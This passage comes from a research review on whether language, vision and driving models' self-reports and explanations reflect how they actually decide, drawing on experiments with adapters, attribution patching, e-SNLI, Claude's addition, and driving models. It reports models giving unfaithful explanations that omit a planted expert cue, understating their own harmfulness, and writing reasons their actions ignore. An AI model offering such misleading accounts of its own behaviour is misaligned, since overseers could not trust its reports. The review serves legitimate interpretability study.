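Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 on inputs and outputs of a code-named function, such as $f(x) = 3x + 2$, then asked it to describe the function. The model almost always failed when it had adapters in every layer, but often succeeded with an adapter in a single early or middle layer. They think adapters in every layer probably overfit the training examples. But overfitting alone would not explain the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose reports did not improve when training was restricted to late layers.

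A model can also store new facts where it cannot use them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models pairs of facts, such as which gene is active in embryos and which drug targets that gene. They then asked the models which drug targets the gene active in embryos. Six models memorised over 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the combined questions. Copying the model's internal state from one layer to another multiplied that accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, so the models held information that they were failing to use.

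These gains are an upper limit, because Dai and colleagues searched for the layers where copying worked best. They also turned the idea into a training method that makes a middle layer's state resemble a later layer's. This nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on the combined questions without copying at test time. They suggest that ordinary training often doesn't produce this resemblance because, once a model has memorised a fact, the loss is too small to change the model much further.

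It remains unclear why the preferences in Qwen3-32B moved to earlier layers. Training rewarded only choices, so nothing in it favoured putting the preferences in layers where they would also help the model report them. Developers could restrict training to early layers, as in the 14-billion-parameter experiment, but they would need to know which layers work for the kind of knowledge they want the model to report.

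### Testing for a shared cause

If a choice and a report depend on the same preferences inside the network, they should rely on the same weights. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training small adapters on one new character at a time. They trained each adapter twice on the same data, once on top of the frozen step-1,000 checkpoint and once on top of the frozen step-3,000 checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

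They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of an adapter contributes to the output. At each place $s$ where the adapter acts, it adds some numbers $\delta_s$ to the network's internal state. The researchers scaled all these contributions by a factor $\beta$ that rises from 0 (adapter off) to 1 (fully on). Let $\mathcal{L}(\beta)$ measure how far the output is from that of the full adapter. The score of each part is approximately

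$$a_s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_s \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\beta_k)}{\partial (\beta_k \delta_s)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, and $K = 7$ is the number of values of $\beta$ used. A strongly negative score means that the part moves the output a long way towards that of the full adapter. The researchers computed one long list of scores for choices, $a^{\text{act}}$, and one for reports, $a^{\text{report}}$. Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity of the two:

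$$\frac{a^{\text{act}} \cdot a^{\text{report}}}{\lVert a^{\text{act}} \rVert \, \lVert a^{\text{report}} \rVert}$$

The average was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the accurate group, the most important layer was 38 for both choices and reports. In the inaccurate group, it was 38 for reports but 49 for choices. The models in the inaccurate group seem to have added the information for choosing too late for it to be used in their reports.

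Attribution scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also switched parts of the adapters on and off. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top $k$, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the others to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in the accurate group, which suggests that choices and reports shared more weights throughout those adapters.

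This is the most direct evidence so far that an accurate report can also be grounded. The method doesn't use the report's content, so people could in principle apply it to reports that nobody can check.

The two groups overlap. Similarity varied widely among the accurate adapters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so a low score is weak evidence about any one adapter. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate adapter with a low score may give ungrounded reports.

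The comparison also uses only two frozen checkpoints, and every accurate adapter is on the later one, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have raised similarity. A test within one checkpoint avoids this problem. Among 100 characters at step 1,000, those with more accurate reports tended to have higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

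### Models that describe a learned tendency

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), in which models gave much simpler reports. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to take the riskier of two options, though the training data never labelled it as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two more of Betley and colleagues' settings. In one, the models learned to write insecure code, and in the other they learned to steer a conversation until the user said a particular word.

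Betley and colleagues left open whether such reports were grounded or an instance of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing.

Wang and colleagues found a simple mechanism for the risk result. An adapter changed the internal state in almost the same direction on a training example as on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, the adapter turned the state $h$ into $h + v$, where $v$ is a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. Training a steering vector directly, without an adapter, also produced models that described their attitude to risk.

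They hypothesize that the original model already represents risk in a form that many of its computations use. In their account, training on risky choices pushes the model's state towards that representation, which changes the choices and makes "risk-seeking" a more likely answer to a question about the model. For a model trained to be cautious, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

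Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to the other two settings. With a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code. For the conversation game, they did so in 66% of answers with one target word and 56% with another. A single steering vector did about as well. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and neither produced many correct descriptions in the other setting, so the models had not acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

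*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the steering-vector result as a sign that such self-descriptions are partly introspective. The vector seems to affect both the choices and the reports, so the reports may well be grounded. But a general push towards risk could produce the same answer without the model representing anything about its own choices. Asking the steered model about other people's attitudes to risk would help separate these explanations. If it described everyone as risk-seeking, its accurate description of itself would be much weaker evidence of introspection.

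A fixed vector also leaves out details. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples but failed to report that they had a trigger, although Betley and colleagues had more success getting models to report triggers. One fixed vector can't explain Plunkett and colleagues' results either, because the same model gives different weights for Macbeth and Thor, but a vector tied to each name might. In the experiments with code names, adding a vector only at the code name was enough for the model to describe the function behind it.

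Self-descriptions can also change more than behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them broadly harmful, then trained them on correct answers to reverse this. Across 15 models, including some trained on code, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

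After the repair, however, the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while the harmfulness measured in their responses fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the measured score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. But judged by the self-ratings alone, the repair would have seemed much more effective than it was, especially for the two smaller models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of untrained self-description unreliable.

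### A constraint followed but not listed

In the clearest negative result, training taught a model the intended behaviour but did not enable it to report that behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model first wrote 900 ordinary recipes. A program replaced the banned ingredients, for example butter with olive oil, and the model was then trained on the edited recipes. The training data never mentioned a constraint.

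A second version learned from rewards instead of examples. It wrote several recipes for each dish and earned more for the ones with fewer banned ingredients. Agarwal tested both versions on 100 new dishes:

| Test | Original model | Trained on edited recipes | Trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ingredient list avoids all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names a banned ingredient that a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
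| Banned ingredients it lists as ones it avoids, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In the last test, the models had to list what they would use in a dish, then what a traditional chef would add that they would avoid. Their scores fell even though they now had something to report.

The 0.48 should not count as self-knowledge, because the original model had no constraint and so named some of the five ingredients for other reasons. A score of 5 was also unrealistic for most dishes, since a chef would rarely use all five ingredients in one. The scores still show that training on the behaviour did not produce the corresponding list.

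Agarwal's explanation is that the models seem to have learned to suppress the words for the banned ingredients, whoever was cooking. A model that has become unlikely to output "garlic" will leave it out of its own recipes, but also out of its description of a chef's recipe and its list of things to avoid. Agarwal had expected training on rewards to preserve more knowledge than training on edited recipes, because the model would have to infer the reason for the reward, but it preserved less. The edited recipes contained plenty of other information about cooking, while the reward depended only on the banned words.

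Two attempts to repair the reports failed. One rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes and including them in a chef's. These rewards had opposite effects on the model's use of the same words, and it came to include the ingredients almost everywhere. The other attempt added 20 questions about the constraint to the training data, each with an answer that named all five ingredients. The model still listed only 0.16 of them on average.

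The model did much better when asked more directly what it would personally use. Its answers correctly predicted whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best probe of its internal state and 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model has access to the constraint but fails to list it on request. However, listing ingredients is close to writing a recipe. Suppressing "garlic" would remove it from both outputs, so the answer would be accurate even if the model had no representation of a rule.

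### Why some knowledge becomes reportable

The recipe model had 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models of that size could not report their preferences either. Model size may therefore account for much of the contrast with the 32-billion-parameter model, although one success and a few failures are not enough to establish a threshold. Recipe training also suppressed the words that the report needed. In the preference experiments, training changed how likely the model was to answer "A" or "B", but the reports consisted of numbers.

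Reports may also be more likely to reflect task knowledge when the question closely resembles the task. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, the choice and report prompts differ only in the instruction about what to output, so the report prompt probably triggers the same retrieval of Prometheus's tastes. The recipe model likewise did well on a question close to its task and badly on one that required a comparison with a chef.

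Training can also build on what the model already represents. Risk is a familiar concept, unlike a ban on five unrelated ingredients. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested how existing representations affect learning new facts. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, trained models to pair Paris with "crab", and tested whether the models also paired Munich with it, without mentioning continents. Across 70 relations of this kind, a linear probe's accuracy on the original relation before training predicted success on the new one, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. Probe accuracy was a better predictor than whether the model could state the original fact. If self-reports work similarly, a tendency should become reportable more easily when it matches a concept that a probe can already read than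 when it follows an arbitrary rule.

These explanations predict different results for the recipe model. If the location of the knowledge is the main problem, training only the model's early layers should make its lists more accurate. If the suppressed words are the problem, that training should help little, but the model should do better when it can pick the banned ingredients by number from a list in the prompt.

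## Explanations produced alongside a decision

To train a network to explain its decisions, people have to write example explanations. They can explain why an answer is right, but they can't see how the network arrived at it. The same weights may therefore learn two separate skills, giving the answer and writing what a person would write about it.

### Learning reasons from people

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is labeled neutral. In one neutral pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The explanation is that a child is not necessarily a daughter and a woman is not necessarily a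 mother. The annotators saw the correct label before writing their explanations.

The researchers then trained a joint network with a label head and an explanation head. The explanation head also receives the label as a word: the correct label during training, and the network's own choice afterwards. For a pair $x$ with correct label $y^*$ and human explanation $r^*$, the loss is

$$L = -\alpha \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) - (1 - \alpha) \log p_\theta(r^* \mid x, y^*)$$

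where $\alpha$ sets the weight on the label. The target $r^*$ is the same however the network reaches its label. In this dataset, for example, the word "sleeping" in the second sentence usually goes with a contradiction, so a network could output "contradiction" whenever it sees that word. The honest explanation would be that the second sentence contains "sleeping". No annotator wrote that, so giving it would raise the loss. When the network's method differs from a person's, training favours the person's reason.

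Such shortcuts work much better for labels than for explanations. A network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. Camburu and colleagues see this as an advantage of explanations because they are harder to fake. In a joint network, however, the label head can use the shortcut while the explanation head uses both sentences, and in that case a correct explanation is no evidence that the label came from sound reasoning.

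The joint network's label accuracy was 83.96%, almost the same as the 84.01% reached without learning to explain. But when it labeled a test case correctly, its explanation was correct only 34.68% of the time. The researchers had chosen its settings for label accuracy alone. A similar network that they trained and selected only for explanations reached 49.8%.

### Pipelines and joint models

A pipeline ties an answer to a reason by letting the answer depend on little else. One network writes a reason from the question, and a second picks an answer after reading only the reason and the possible answers. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) compared this design with a joint model that outputs an answer followed by a reason. All the networks were copies of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The table gives the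 percentage of correct answers on e-SNLI and on two sets of commonsense questions with human-written reasons.

| Dataset | Answer only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| Commonsense, three choices | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| Commonsense, five choices | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

The pipeline did badly on commonsense questions partly because human reasons assume that the reader knows the question. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human reason is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Even a network given human-written reasons got only 68.63% of the five-choice questions right without the question, against 80.84% with it.

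The joint model lost less accuracy, but nothing in its design ties the answer to the reason. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn both tasks well without relying on shared information. Wu and colleagues proved that a similar no-transfer solution is possible for wide backbones. To check for this, Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether the answer and the reason are associated inside the model.

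### Two tests of association

The first test, "robustness equivalence", checks whether noise affects both outputs at about the same level. The researchers added random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the numbers that represent each input word, then measured how often the answer changed and how good the reason remained. They scored reasons by how much they helped a separate model find the correct answer:

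$$Q = \text{accuracy with question and reason} - \text{accuracy with question alone}$$

On the three-choice questions, human reasons scored 21.26 percentage points, and the joint model's reasons scored −6.21 without any noise. A negative score means the reasons misled the separate model more often than they helped it.

On this dataset, both outputs were stable up to a variance of 15. Answer accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and the reasons scored lowest at 20. On the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a sensible reason. At 20 it produced fragments of the question and "a hamburger is a hamburger". Wiegreffe and colleagues found the same pattern on the other two datasets and concluded that answers and reasons were strongly associated.

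This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. $Q$ would partly follow answer accuracy in any case, because a good reason for a wrong answer misleads the separate model and lowers the score. Noise strong enough to reduce the output to fragments may also stop the network from processing the question, which would ruin any two outputs that depend on the question.

The second test, "feature importance agreement", asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the list of numbers that represents input word $i$, and let $\ell_k$ be the score the network gives to the $k$-th word of its output. The importance of word $i$ is

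$$a_i^{\text{answer}} = \sum_{k \in \text{answer}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i} \right\rVert_1, \qquad a_i^{\text{reason}} = \sum_{k \in \text{reason}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i} \right\rVert_1$$

Each term measures how strongly a small change to the input word would change one output word's score. The researchers masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words with the highest importance, retrained the model on the masked text, and compared it with a model retrained after random masking.

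They first confirmed that masking the words important for one output damaged that output more than random masking did. They then tested whether masking those words also damaged the other output. Masking the words most important for the reason lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the words most important for the answer. Masking the words important for the answer also damaged the reasons more than random masking did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets.

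### Why association is not enough

If one internal state causes both the answer and the reason, noise that destroys that state should damage both, and the input words that affect it should matter for both. A model whose answers and reasons lack this association is therefore unlikely to give grounded reports. Wiegreffe and colleagues test for the association as a necessary condition, and say that passing their tests is not enough to show that reports are grounded.

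The "sleeping" shortcut shows why. Suppose the first sentence describes a child playing and the second describes the child sleeping. The network outputs "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", then explains that a child cannot play and sleep at once. The same word matters for both outputs, and enough noise would ruin both, so the network could pass both tests. But it would still output "contradiction" if the first sentence described a child lying in bed with closed eyes, so the explanation did not reflect how it chose the label.

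The answer's text can also create an association between the answer and the reason. The joint T5 model writes its answer first, so the reason can depend on the words in the answer. If noise changes the answer to "indigestion", the model can compose a reason for indigestion from that word alone. The reason then depends on the answer but not on the state that produced it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, found evidence that sharing weights is not enough to keep a model's answers and explanations consistent. They trained two T5 models, each using the same weights to answer questions and write explanations. One wrote its explanations after seeing its own answer, and the other wrote them from the question alone. A separate model then predicted each model's answers from the questions and explanations. On e-SNLI, its predictions were right 99.97% of the time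 for the model that explained after seeing its answer, and 93.72% for the other. The explanations often gave the answer away, as human ones do. The separate model could guess the label from a human e-SNLI explanation alone about 97% of the time. Among explanations that did not give the answer away, those written from the question alone tended to mislead the separate model.

### Overlap before any explanation training

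Association can also come from the architecture. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to output a class and a score for how much each image patch contributed to it. Their loss has the same form as e-SNLI's, but the target explanations come from existing methods for analysing classifiers rather than people.

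They estimated how much each attention unit (usually called an attention head, but distinct from an output head) affected the classification loss and the explanation loss. The correlation between the two sets of effects averaged 0.49 in a smaller model and 0.90 in a larger one. In the smaller model, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.98 within each of the first six layers but only 0.43 in the last layer. The larger model's explanation targets came from a method that uses the classifier's own gradients, which may have raised its correlation.

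Networks trained only to classify had about the same overlap, at 0.54 and 0.90, so training on explanations had produced no detectable increase. A high overlap therefore can't establish that a network has learned to explain its decisions.

The ability to explain seems to depend mainly on later layers. Yoshikawa and colleagues took the weight changes that explanation training caused in one network and added them to networks trained only to classify other images. In the smaller model, changing only the last six layers gave 84% of the improvement on one measure of explanation quality, while changing only the first six gave essentially none. The explanations may still be accurate, and in other tests the researchers found them "faithful" to the models' predictions. But the shared early layers could supply the same visual features to quite different computations for classifying and explaining.

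### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computed its answer to a question and compared this with the model's own explanation. To trace the computation, they built an approximate copy of the model from "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, and identified which features contributed to the output.

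When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. Asked how it got there, it gave the method people learn at school:

| Step | Computation traced from "95" | Method in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1 |
| Size of the sum | Something near 36 plus something near 60 is near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 in the tens place |
| Result | The two paths combine to give 95 | 9 and 5 make 95 |

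One of the two parallel paths finds only the last digit of the sum, and the other estimates only its rough size. In a companion experiment, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has a different last digit but roughly the same size. The model's explanation is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the traced computation contains no step that carries a one.

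Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. Its ability to add developed because training kept whatever internal computation gave good predictions, whether or not it matched the method in those explanations.

The researchers traced only the answer "95", not the words of the explanation, so it is unknown which features produced "carried the 1". The model may have used some of the same features to write the explanation. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model predicts times in astronomical tables and publication years in journal citations, so it could well have helped to produce "6+9=15". In that case, the answer and the explanation would share a feature, but the explanation would still be wrong about the method.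 To describe the method correctly, the model would also need information about how it had used that feature, in a form it could put into words.

The features the model uses for adding may be why it can correctly state that 6 + 9 is 15, so shared features could still be useful for reports about the world. Its mistake was in a report about itself. The case also doesn't show that a model could never learn to describe its method, because this model's training had no examples that described the two parallel paths. It is also a single example, and the researchers say their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

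### When researchers know the cause

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by causing the decision themselves. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a domain expert endorses a wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the choice to the expert's opinion in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

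These omissions make the explanations misleading, but they don't show whether the expert's opinion affected what the model wrote. A model might write its explanation from the chosen answer alone. Or the opinion that caused the answer might also influence the explanation without being mentioned, for example by making the model describe the wrong answer more confidently.

Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for evidence that the explanation used the opinion. In the most promising case, a direction in one model's internal state encoded which answer the expert had endorsed, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is perfect). Changing the state along this direction affected what the model was about to write in its explanation more than changing it along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the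 effect did not depend on which answer the expert had endorsed.

None of the methods showed that the three main models' explanations used the expert's opinion. A fourth model passed by one measure, but the changes to its state were larger in one condition than in the other. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the link remains unproven, since the explanation could use the opinion through a part of the network that the tests missed.

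*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) starts from the explanation instead, picking out its main concepts and testing whether the model's internal representations of them influence the answer. This test could expose an invented reason, but a reason that passes may still be one the model learned from people, if people happen to use the same concept.

### Training reasons on the network's own decisions

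Developers can also replace the human explanations with a training signal that depends on the network. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, trained one model to classify a text and highlight the words that support each class. For class $c$, the model gives every word a highlight value between 0 and 1, written together as $m^c$. Training uses these values to make two altered texts:

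$$x^c = m^c x + (1 - m^c)\, b, \qquad \bar{x}^c = (1 - m^c)\, x + m^c b$$

where $b$ is an uninformative filler. The first text keeps the highlighted words, and the second keeps the rest. The same model then classifies both. The highlights earn a low loss if the model finds the correct class from $x^c$ and gives it a low probability on $\bar{x}^c$. Training does not adjust the classifier to do better on the altered texts, so the highlights have to fit the classifier and not the other way round.

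If a classifier relied on "sleeping" to detect contradictions, highlighting that word would now lower the loss. Human-written explanations gave the network no such incentive. Human preferences still have some influence on the training, because additional terms in the loss favour compact, continuous passages of the kind people tend to mark.

Highlights also convey much less than a sentence can, because they show which words matter but not what the network does with them. For 36 + 59, the correct highlights would cover both numbers, whether the model carried a one or combined a rough estimate of 92 with a last digit of 5.

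## Explanations written before an action

If a model writes its reasons before acting, its action can depend on what it has written. Developers of driving and robot models often use this order so that people can read the reasoning and perhaps correct it. The same weights usually produce both the text and the action, so researchers can also use these models to test whether joint training makes reports reflect task knowledge.

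### Two routes to the action

Let $o$ be what the model observes, such as camera images and the car's speed. Let $z$ be the text it writes and $a$ the action it takes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the probability that the model produces a given text and action as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o) \cdot \pi(a \mid z, o)$$

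The first factor is the probability of the text given the observation. The second is the probability of the action given both the text and the observation. Because $o$ appears in the second factor too, the model can choose its action from the observation directly and ignore the text. In that case $\pi(a \mid z, o) = \pi(a \mid o)$, and the equation becomes

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o) \cdot \pi(a \mid o)$$

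The model now computes the text and the action separately from the same observation, as if it had two output heads, so writing the text first has made no difference.

For the action to depend on the text completely, the model would have to lose sight of the observation once it started writing. Foutter and colleagues describe this strict case for a text with steps $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o) \prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k \mid z_{k-1}) \; p(a \mid z_K)$$

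In the driving model, the steps are a scene description, a justification, and a named manoeuvre such as "lane keeping". If the strict equation held, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" would always make the car turn right.

Suppose a car has been curving left and its cameras show the road continuing left. One planner follows text that the model writes from the camera images. Another ignores the text and extends the car's past motion.

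| Situation | Direction in the text | Planner that follows the text | Planner that extends past motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Left | Left | Left |
| Researchers replace the text | Right | Right | Left |
| Researchers mirror the recorded motion | Left | Left | Right |

The two planners produce the same path in ordinary driving, so training on ordinary driving gives them the same loss. Telling which one the model has learned requires an intervention.

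### Driving plans that bypass the text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, ran both interventions. They first built a data set, DriveMind, from about 50,000 moments of real driving, covering 61 kinds of situation. At each moment the model receives images from eight cameras and a text giving the car's current speed, its motion over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. The model must write an analysis of the scene that ends in a driving decision, then predict the car's positions and speeds for the next three seconds.

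GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning that the models learned to imitate. The researchers showed it the path the human driver went on to take and told it to explain that path without revealing that it had information about the future. Like the human explanations in e-SNLI, this reasoning was written with access to the right answer but not to how the network would reach it. The reasoning also contained hints about the correct path, so using it could help the network predict that path during training.

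Song and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on several versions of this data, each with some part left out. They tested the resulting models on 2,800 driving scenarios. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how safely and smoothly the car drives in a simulator. All figures are for three-second plans.

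| Model | Open-loop score | Final distance from the human's path (m) | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning, has all inputs | 92.56 | 1.02 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 1.02 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no cameras | 92.92 | 0.98 | 92.54 |
| Writes reasoning, no motion history | 82.82 | 2.08 | 87.93 |
| Writes reasoning, no history or speed | 57.70 | 4.05 | 81.32 |
| Writes reasoning, no history, speed or route | 54.56 | 4.60 | 79.19 |

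Removing the reasoning, alone or together with the camera images, made almost no difference. Removing the speed, history and route lowered the open-loop score by 38 points, even though the model still had the camera images and could write about the road.

The researchers then replaced the stated decision of the model that writes reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario and let the model continue. Its open-loop score was 92.39. When they replaced the camera images with a contradictory scene, the score was 92.36.

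Song and colleagues ran the mirrored-motion test on a version of the model with further reinforcement learning. When they reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, the direction of the planned manoeuvre also reversed. The reasoning still fitted the camera images, so the model might give correct reasons for a left turn and then plan a right turn. Song and colleagues found such a contradiction in every sample they inspected, but do not report how many they inspected.

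In the mirrored-motion test, the plan changed but the text did not. This result rules out more than the replacement test does. Even if the text had no effect on the plan, the report could still be grounded if one internal estimate of where the car should go produced both. But a change in that estimate should then change the text as well as the plan.

The plans were also very sensitive to small errors in the recorded speed. Adding a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed moved the end of the plan by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. In one scenario, the model wrote that the car should stay stopped at a red light, then planned a sideways swerve.

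Better reasoning did not remove the models' dependence on speed, history and route. Song and colleagues rewarded some models for mentioning the traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians that mattered in each scene. These models learned to mention over 70% of them on average, but when the researchers repeated the sideways-speed test on the earlier model with this reward added, its plans still moved by 5.77 metres. Training the model to write its own reasoning first and then plan from it did not remove the dependence either.

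### What the driving score can detect

One objection is that this benchmark requires little reasoning. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so extending its past motion matches the human driver well. Song and colleagues accept that the high scores partly reflect this weakness.

The scoring rule is also lenient. A plan can get full marks if it stays within 6 metres of the human's path and its heading stays within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees). In a sample published by Song and colleagues, the car moves at 3.7 metres per second and follows a gentle left curve, ending 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left. A plan that kept the initial velocity would end about 2.5 metres from that point, close enough for full marks.

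This weakens the replacement test in particular. If someone replaced the decision in this sample with "brake to a stop", a car that did so would end about 4.6 metres from the human's position and could still get full marks. At 10 metres per second, braking would leave the car about 15 metres short of where it would otherwise have been, so the plan would fail. The score of 92.39 is therefore good evidence that plans rarely followed the false decision at higher speeds, but it doesn't rule out some influence at low speeds. The comparison with and without reasoning doesn't have this problem, because the distances in metres are also nearly identical.

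Song and colleagues respond that the model without cameras also matched the full model in their "hard" scenarios, such as turns and lane changes, scoring 91.53 against 91.31. But that could equally mean that these scenarios do not require camera input. A better test would use scenarios where a model without cameras fails.

The low score without speed, history and route is also hard to interpret, because images from a single moment do not show the car's speed and reasoning cannot recover a route the model was not given. To find out whether reasoning helps without the shortcut, the researchers would need to compare models with and without reasoning when neither has these inputs. Their published comparisons do not include this.

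In this experiment, training the model jointly on reasons and actions, with the reasons first, did not make the actions depend on the reasons when the model had an easier way to get the actions right. This does not establish that reasoning and planning are separate in general.

### When the text changes the action

Other models do depend on their text. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning without changing its images or weights. The model's F1 score for navigation decisions, a measure of accuracy where 100% is perfect, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

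They also propose a measure of how much the reasoning supports the correct decision $d$:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, q, r) - \log p(d \mid v, q, \tilde{r})$$

Here $v$ is the visual input, $q$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reasoning, and $\tilde{r}$ is filler of the same length. If the model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.8 with the reasoning and 0.1 with the filler, $c_r$ is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. If the model bypasses the reasoning, the two probabilities are equal and $c_r$ is zero.

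*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot model called DeepThinkVLA in a simulator. The robot failed more often when the researchers changed the instruction to name the wrong thing. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with what it had written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

Corrupting the reasoning hurt performance most in tasks where language alone determines the goal. This may explain why the results differ from Song and colleagues'. The camera can't show the robot which goal the user wants, and in the repair test only the reasoning contained the correct goal. In Song and colleagues' test, the model already had the car's speed and past motion, which were enough to predict most of its path. A model is more likely to use its reasoning if the reasoning contains information that is necessary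 for the action and hard to get elsewhere.

An action may use only part of the reasoning written before it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to which objects the reasoning named, but not to the order of the steps, the spatial terms or whether the text was coherent. A person might read "move left around the cup, then pick up the bowl" as a plan, while the robot uses only the word "bowl". Similarly, when Claude added 36 and 59, it used the right digits but not the method it described in its explanation.

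Making an action depend on text also has a drawback, because mistakes in the text become mistakes in the action. Lin and colleagues found that reasoning before acting helped weaker models but could make stronger ones worse. In both driving and robot tasks, models that chose the action first and explained it afterwards did better than both models that reasoned first and models that wrote no reasoning.

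That last result fits Caruana's finding that training a model on extra outputs can improve the main one. Learning to explain seems to have improved the features the models act on, even though the explanation came after the action. But because of that order, the explanation's text could not directly affect the action, so better decisions are no evidence that the explanations are grounded.

### Training text and action to agree

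Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving brings better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model: one trained on annotated demonstrations, and one also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator compared the two versions' reasoning on 200 samples, and the researchers measured which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

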